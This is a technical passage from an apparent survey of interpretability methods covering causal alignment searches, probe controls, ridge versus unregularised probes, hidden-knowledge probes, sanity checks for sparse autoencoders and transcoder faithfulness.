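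Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They first used DAS to find a direction carrying the order of the two names in the hidden units of a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They then searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. To detect a dormant route, they removed the part of each direction that could not affect later computation and repeated the swap. If the direction is genuine, most of the swap's effect should remain.

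| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the model's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference has reversed, in favour of the wrong name.)

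Wu and colleagues reject the label "illusion", pointing out that the toy network's genuine direction also fails the check. That direction, the third unit, has a part that cannot affect the output, because changes to the second unit can offset some changes to the third. With that part removed, the swap moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would reject the unit that does the copying. Wu and colleagues also consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failed alignment, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection. Several components often contribute to the answer, so one that consistently removes half of the lead may matter even if it seldom changes it.

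Wu and colleagues are right that a failed check is not proof of a dormant route. But their objection doesn't explain why swapping one direction in the layer has a much larger effect than swapping the entire layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge one harmless explanation, that the layer might have two opposing parts that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely. Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with that of swapping the whole component takes little compute, and a large discrepancy is a reason to investigate further.

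*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the problem that does not depend on disconnected directions. In its example, a language model has an additional neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The rest of the model does not use this neuron, so the model's behavior is unchanged. But a mapping can combine the neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Under that mapping, swapping a man for a woman changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

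They found such mappings in real models, including one for this nonsensical rule in the language model Pythia-1b. They used a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. They proved that linear maps can be parasitic in this way, and that pure rotations can be too, under stricter conditions.

The more worrying case involves an algorithm that researchers might actually propose. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it plausibly does so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping succeeded. When the researchers removed the two dimensions it found, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with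 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average.

The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions for addition, but it isn't conclusive, because other components can compensate for a missing one. The same carry signal could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no account of carrying predicts. The positions of the prompts in the two-dimensional space didn't fit a carry mechanism either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to points throughout this space and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, both groups of prompts lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated the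 groups was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

On this account, joining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful even if both affect the output, so the objection from Wu and colleagues does not apply. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but the authors concede that independence inside a network is hard to define. An untrained control would probably not catch these mappings either, since they rely on a way of changing the output that the network acquired in training. Removing the state and testing a deliberately wrong algorithm are better ways to expose them.

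### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests need a proposed algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares two networks directly, on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method, called Congruity, has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that do not contribute to the task. Each variant should still use its parent's algorithm.
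2. Measure how closely the internal representations of one network match those of its own variant and those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat many times in both directions, and count how often the network is at least as close to its own variant.

If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If it is closer to its variant only half the time, the two networks can't be distinguished by their representations, and the score is 1.

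The researchers first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They devised six ways to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish them. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected partial similarity.

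Earlier circuit studies found that, on the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit and Pythia models use another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The exceptions were Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which each had a raised score with one of the GPT-2 models. The researchers could not fully explain this.

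The method does not require guessing an algorithm, but it still depends on knowing which components matter, because altering an important one would produce a variant with a different mechanism. It also uses interventions only to create the variants, and then compares representations. Similar representations can affect the output differently, as the language models with nearly interchangeable attention patterns showed. A high score is therefore a good reason to test whether an explanation of one network applies to the other, by making the same swaps in both.

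## Judging a probe

Researchers who train an accurate probe on a network's activations may conclude any of three things:

1. The information can be read from the activations.
2. The network uses the information to produce its answers.
3. The network uses it along the probe's direction, so moving an activation along that direction changes the answers accordingly.

Accuracy on new data supports only the first claim. For example, in the small copying network with hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), a probe on the first unit recovers the input perfectly, but the network produces its output from the third unit. For this probe, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

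### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Much of a flexible probe's accuracy may come from the probe's own added capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

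*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real labels, the three probes are almost equally accurate. The largest is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

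*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for the control only memorises each word's label. A low score on random labels therefore shows that the probe cannot easily memorise words, but it may still be able to work out parts of speech from context.

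A control is more informative when it targets a shortcut that the probe could plausibly use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

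Even a well-designed control cannot show that the network uses the property a probe extracts. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it. The paper proposes suppressing the property in the network instead. If the network stays accurate, it does not need the property, but the paper warns that a drop in accuracy does not prove the property matters, since the suppression may have damaged something else.

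### Why the best decoder can point the wrong way

A probe can also miss the direction the network uses because of how researchers fit it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive this for probes that predict a number *f* as a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. An unregularised probe uses the weights that minimise the squared error. A *ridge* probe uses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights.

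The derivation describes the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Each weight can then be found separately. Let *z* be the coordinate along one direction, with *z* and *f* both measured from their averages over *n* examples. The weight *w* on that direction minimises

Σ(wz − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf, and dividing by *n* gives

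w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n).

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance of *z* and *f* divided by the variance of *z*. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to *f* has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of *z* and *f*. Its weight is then about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as the variation in activations along the direction shrinks toward zero.

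Suppose we have 10,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. One direction has high variance and carries real information about the target. Another has low variance, and its correlation with the target is 0.01, which is typical of chance in a sample of this size.

| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.01 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.5 | 0.01 |
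| Covariance with the target | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.05 | 1 |
| Weight with λ/n = 1 | 0.0495 | 0.0001 |

The unregularised probe gives the quiet direction twenty times as much weight as the loud one. This hardly affects its predictions, because the quiet coordinate barely varies, but it makes the probe a poor guide for interventions. Suppose a base and a donor differ by 10 along the loud direction. Swapping along the unregularised probe's direction moves the base only about 0.025 along the loud direction, while swapping along the ridge probe's direction moves it almost the full 10.

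Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a system must track the probability of each hidden state, so the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. They changed the network's activations until the probe's reading matched a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the network's output with the correct one. The mean squared difference is the *intervention loss*.

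The second network was Llama-2-7B, which completed sentences about the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. The researchers replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with that of another person, the donor. The intervention loss was the mean squared difference between the decade the model predicted after the swap and the donor's actual decade. They used the direction or plane found by DAS as a reference.

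| Network | How the direction was found | Probe loss | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Toy transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.00195 |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

On both networks, the probe that decoded most accurately worked worst for interventions. On the toy transformer, the ridge probe's decoding error was about 40 times larger than the unregularised probe's, but its intervention loss was about 110 times smaller. On Llama-2-7B, an intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as the loss with no intervention. The unregularised probes were nearly at right angles to what DAS found (84.7° and 89.8°), while the ridge probes were within 30° of it.

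Testing the probe on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the unregularised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out data, above the ridge probe's 0.28. But on the toy transformer, the unregularised probe still decoded held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, and its direction still had no effect. Chance covariance cannot fully explain the toy transformer result, since the main analysis used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not explain why a direction with so little variance is related to the target at all.

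The derivation shows why unregularised probes are unreliable, but it does not guarantee that ridge probes find the right direction. Emneby and colleagues chose each penalty for its low intervention loss and reported that loss on the same data. This biases the comparison in favour of the ridge probes, although choosing among about a dozen penalties could not produce gaps this large. Control was also only partial on Llama-2-7B, where an intervention loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 for no intervention. As the penalty increased, decoding always got worse, but the intervention loss fell and then rose, so the best penalty for interventions has to be found by intervening.

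Most probes classify instead of predicting a number, and the derivation does not cover those. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a similar family of directions for two classes:

direction ∝ (within-class covariance + λI)⁻¹ × (difference between the class means),

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to telling the classes apart, and a very large one gives the plain difference between their means. The researchers added each direction to the activations of three language models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but they shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference in means. The gap therefore depends on the concept, although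 in all six combinations of model and concept the best direction for steering had a larger λ than the best one for probing.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that a direction for a concept could make related words more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. A claim that a network uses a probe's direction should therefore also state which inputs it was tested on. The paper also found that, across four models, restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the output raised median steering scores by 17% to 118% but lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently gain a little accuracy from directions that have little effect on the rest of the network.

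### Features a probe reads and features that drive the answer

A probe's direction may affect a model's answers even if most of the features that the probe appears to rely on do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe had an AUC of 0.98 even though the prompts told the model to answer deceptively.

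The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to compare the probe with the model. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings, though chance alone would predict about 0.02. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of up to 200 features.

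They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed. The shared set came from features that ranked high on both longer lists.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
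| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe moved its score more than the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. Alignment is a poor guide because a feature contributes to the probe's score only when it is active, and a well-aligned feature may rarely be active. The set chosen by alignment and activation together had the largest effect on both the probe and the model, so a probe can help find the features that matter, but its weights alone are not enough.

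Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, which gives limited support to the third claim for this probe. The other answers stayed the same, either because the model has other ways to produce them or because its preferences were too strong to reverse. The intervention also did not make the model honest. In one test of the shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

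The contrast between the two kinds of features was weaker when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, while ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary.

Tiwari and colleagues also considered a logistic-regression probe, but rejected it because the features it weighted most depended on the penalty. As the penalty increased, the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unregularised version (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) fell from 0.62 to 0.07, while its training accuracy stayed at or above 98%. The penalty therefore has to be justified before anyone can list the features such a probe uses.

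### Probes that beat the model's own answers

Some probes give the right answer where the model gives a wrong one. This may have a general cause, such as added capacity, but the model may also hold information that does not show in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this *hidden knowledge* in *Inside-Out*. To compare ways of scoring answers, they pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states does better on this measure than any score based on its output probabilities.

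The three output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its "True" probabilities in five, and the probe in all eight.

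Over about 1,700 questions, the probe beat the best output score for all three models, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect and the output scores were not. The questions covered only four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), so the probe may also have learned what correct answers of these kinds tend to look like. The comparison also included only three output scores, and others might do better. The results are good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the usual output scores, but they do not show that the model uses that information.

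Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which such information is lost. They gave 1,200 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, to the language model Qwen3-0.6B and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUC of 0.96.

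The model's outputs contained most of this information. Its margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. Valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones, but the model always answered "yes" because all the margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, did just as well. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin close to zero.

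| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one for a different reason. In 113 of its 1,200 responses, it wrote neither "yes" nor "no". Comparing a probe only with written answers would have counted these responses as hidden knowledge too.

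When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | About as low | Nothing a linear probe can find |

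The researchers also tried the diagnoses on a task where the smallest model had to judge where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. The model again answered "yes" every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the answer was essentially absent. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which is closer to concealment. The three diagnoses do not cover every failure. When they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse order, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

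Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output scores already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. This holds for their logic task but does not carry over to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, which rest on ranking answers to the same question. A misplaced threshold cannot explain those results, because adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also did better than the probability of "True", a score much like the margin.

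Correcting a model's outputs can still leave a large gap between its accuracy and a probe's. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B whether statements were true, false or unknown. On one test with unfamiliar vocabulary, the model scored "unknown" highest for 999 of 1,000 statements. Adjusting the scores for two of the labels, using only the expected share of each label, raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. A probe reached 83.0%. The probe could have done better because it found information that the outputs concealed, or because it was trained on correct answers.

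A probe may not detect the judgement it appears to detect. Villuri and colleagues trained a version of their logic probe on activations from prompts without the premises. Logical validity can't be judged without the premises, yet this probe had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the full version, evidently because many invalid conclusions looked implausible in themselves. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the AUC without premises fell to 0.59 while the full probe still reached 0.92, so part of the full probe's success did depend on the logic.

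A further control is to train the same probe on another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well in most cases, probably because models tend to find the same questions hard. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. A probe that predicts a model's errors may therefore be detecting hard questions, which does not require that model's own activations.

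A probe trained on correct answers might compute them itself instead of reading them from the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this on three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B, using about as many wrong answers as right ones. From activations at the equals sign, one set of probes recovered the first digit of the model's answer and another recovered the first digit of the true sum, each with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contained both digits, even when they differed.

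If the second set of probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded wherever they could read the two numbers being added. Probes at layer 5 of 26 could already read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the true sum did well only in much deeper layers. This is evidence against the probes doing all of the addition, though they may still have done some of it. The deeper layers may represent the numbers in a form that is easier to add, or they may hold a rough version of the sum that the probe completes. Sun and colleagues favour the second explanation and do not claim that the activations contain a clean copy of the correct answer.

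### What each check allows one to claim

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most demanding, and each one supports a different statement.

1. Test the probe on new data that lacks the likely shortcuts, such as unfamiliar logical structures or invalid conclusions made from the same words as valid ones. If it still works, one can say that the quantity is readable from the activations in more than one dataset.
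2. Train the same kind of probe on a control task, on the raw input and on another model's activations. If the original probe does clearly better, one can say that this network's activations make the information easier to read than the alternatives do. If another model's activations work equally well, the information may simply describe the input.
3. If the probe beats the model's answers, compare it with the model's margin, using a threshold fitted on separate data. If the two are equal, the output scores already contain the information and the final choice of answer loses it. If the probe is still ahead, one can say that it recovers more than the output scores tested, but not yet that the model uses the extra information.
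4. Remove the information from the activations, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. If the answers change much more than in the random case, one can say that the network uses something the removal took away. If they do not change, it probably doesn't need the information for this task, although backup components may be compensating.
5. Swap activations along the probe's own direction on inputs that played no part in choosing the probe or its penalty. Compare the result with no intervention and with the direction found by DAS. If the answers change as predicted, one can say that the network uses the information along this direction, on inputs of the kind tested. If the probe's direction fails and the DAS direction works, the network may well use the information, but the probe has not found where.

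## Judging a sparse dictionary or transcoder

A probe reads one quantity a researcher chose beforehand, whereas a sparse dictionary produces thousands of features at once, and researchers usually have no list of correct features to check them against. They therefore score the dictionary on how well it reconstructs activations and how useful its features seem. A dictionary can score well on both without containing the features the network uses.

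### Training and the usual scores

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them 0. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

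The second term is the *sparsity penalty*, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some designs limit the number of active features directly. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features on each input and sets the others to 0.

A transcoder has the same two parts, but its encoder receives a layer's input and its decoder must produce the layer's output. Dictionary features at a layer's output typically depend on a huge number of neurons, which makes circuits built from them very large. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to avoid this problem. Once a transcoder replaces the layer, a researcher can trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

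Five scores are common:

- *Explained variance* is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average.
- *Loss recovered* measures the effect of splicing the reconstruction into the network in place of the activation. It is 1 if the network predicts the next word as well as before, and 0 if it does as badly as when the activation is all zeros. Researchers also report task accuracy after splicing, or the change in the output distribution.
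- *Automated interpretability* uses one language model to describe a feature from text that activates it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 when half the texts do.
- *Sparse probing* selects the feature, or the few features, that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and trains a probe on those alone.
- *Causal editing* copies selected feature strengths from one input to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. On the RAVEL benchmark, the score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

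Two of these scores have misleading scales. Loss recovered compares the reconstruction with zeroing the activation, which usually ruins the network's predictions, so the score can be high even when the reconstruction does noticeable damage. If the loss is 2.5 normally, 12.5 with zeros and 2.7 with the reconstruction, the score is 98%, although the loss has risen by 8%. On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because half the score is for changing the target attribute and half is for leaving other attributes alone.

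### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether high explained variance means that a dictionary has found the right features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity.

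In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

Explained variance gives more weight to features that appear more often. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances. A dictionary can therefore explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature, including any that matter greatly on the few inputs where they appear.

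Frequency cannot fully explain the failures, because three of the designs also failed when every feature was equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary. With so many directions in so few dimensions, very different dictionaries can approximate the same activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

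The artificial features were independent of one another, but features in a real network probably aren't. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a benchmark with correlated features. A TopK dictionary with 20 active features and a BatchTopK dictionary with 100 both explained about 89–90% of the variance. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK, so dictionaries with nearly equal scores again differed in how well they recovered the true features.

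### Random directions as a baseline

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with baselines whose training was restricted. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's directions were fixed this way, so what each feature responded to was random. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

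The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

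According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained dictionaries in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the nearly frozen one, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained dictionary on every measure.

The editing results are also less striking given the floor of about 0.5. In one test on Llama-3-8B, a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is not far above that floor. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines had little to match.

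The nearly frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it can learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of any given feature, which rules out close alignment with most features but not partial alignment. Their results with tighter limits are more convincing. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 to its starting point, its cosine to any feature at right angles to that point could be at most 0.31, yet the dictionary still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

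These results show that a good score on the usual measures is weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the network's features. Across 30 comparisons with random dictionaries, the trained dictionary was still significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new dictionary and reporting the gap on each measure. They did not test transcoders.

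Another weakness of sparse probing is that a unit can score highly even if it responds most strongly to something other than the target. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for a single unit to detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases, first among a transcoder's features and then among the network's own neurons. The best neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each neuron most strongly, the neuron was almost never responding to the phrase, whereas the selected transcoder feature was doing so for 75.6% of the phrases. A high probing score could not show that the transcoder had specific features that the neurons lacked.

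### Describing contents and describing computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that replacing sparse autoencoders with transcoders changed what a dictionary is meant to describe. A sparse autoencoder models a representation. If its features are understandable and add up to the activation, they are a valid description of what the activation contains, even if the network computes in other terms. A transcoder is also meant to describe how the layer computes its output from its input, and it can get this wrong even when its features are clear and its error is small.

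A sparse autoencoder is limited evidence about computation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that training one makes activations sparse but not the computation that connects them. They propose training dictionaries for a component's input and output together, so that each output feature depends on few input features.

Researchers sometimes accept a transcoder as an explanation of a computation because the outputs look right. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 layers of one type in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders. The altered generator produced qualitatively the same images for the same prompts, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". Similar images show that the transcoders approximate the layers well on those prompts, but not that the features interact as the layers'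 own parts do, which is what a circuit analysis would describe.

Olah notes that a transcoder has limited room to learn a mechanism different from the network's, because it must reproduce the network's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. But his example shows that a transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism within a single layer.

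### The repeated data point

The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It does this with two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. On ordinary random data, most of it zeros, a transcoder finds almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made a small share of the training data, 5% in one experiment, consist of the same list: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer handles this list like any other. The transcoder, however, developed a feature that responds specifically to *p* and outputs *p*:

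contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers and λ here is a weight. The sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut. An accurate description of the layer needs three active features to process *p*, and the shortcut needs only one. Olah found that such features formed when the repetition and the sparsity penalty were together strong enough.

In a version with λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum on *p* is 3, the feature's strength is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9 and no other feature is active, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if the second and third outputs depended on the first input. The transcoder's error on *p* is zero even though it has memorised *p* and the layer has not.

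### Matching the Jacobian

A layer's *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at *p*, the layer and the shortcut have these Jacobians:

| | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 responds to inputs 1, 2, 3 by | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 responds to inputs 1, 2, 3 by | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 responds to inputs 1, 2, 3 by | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

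Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖².

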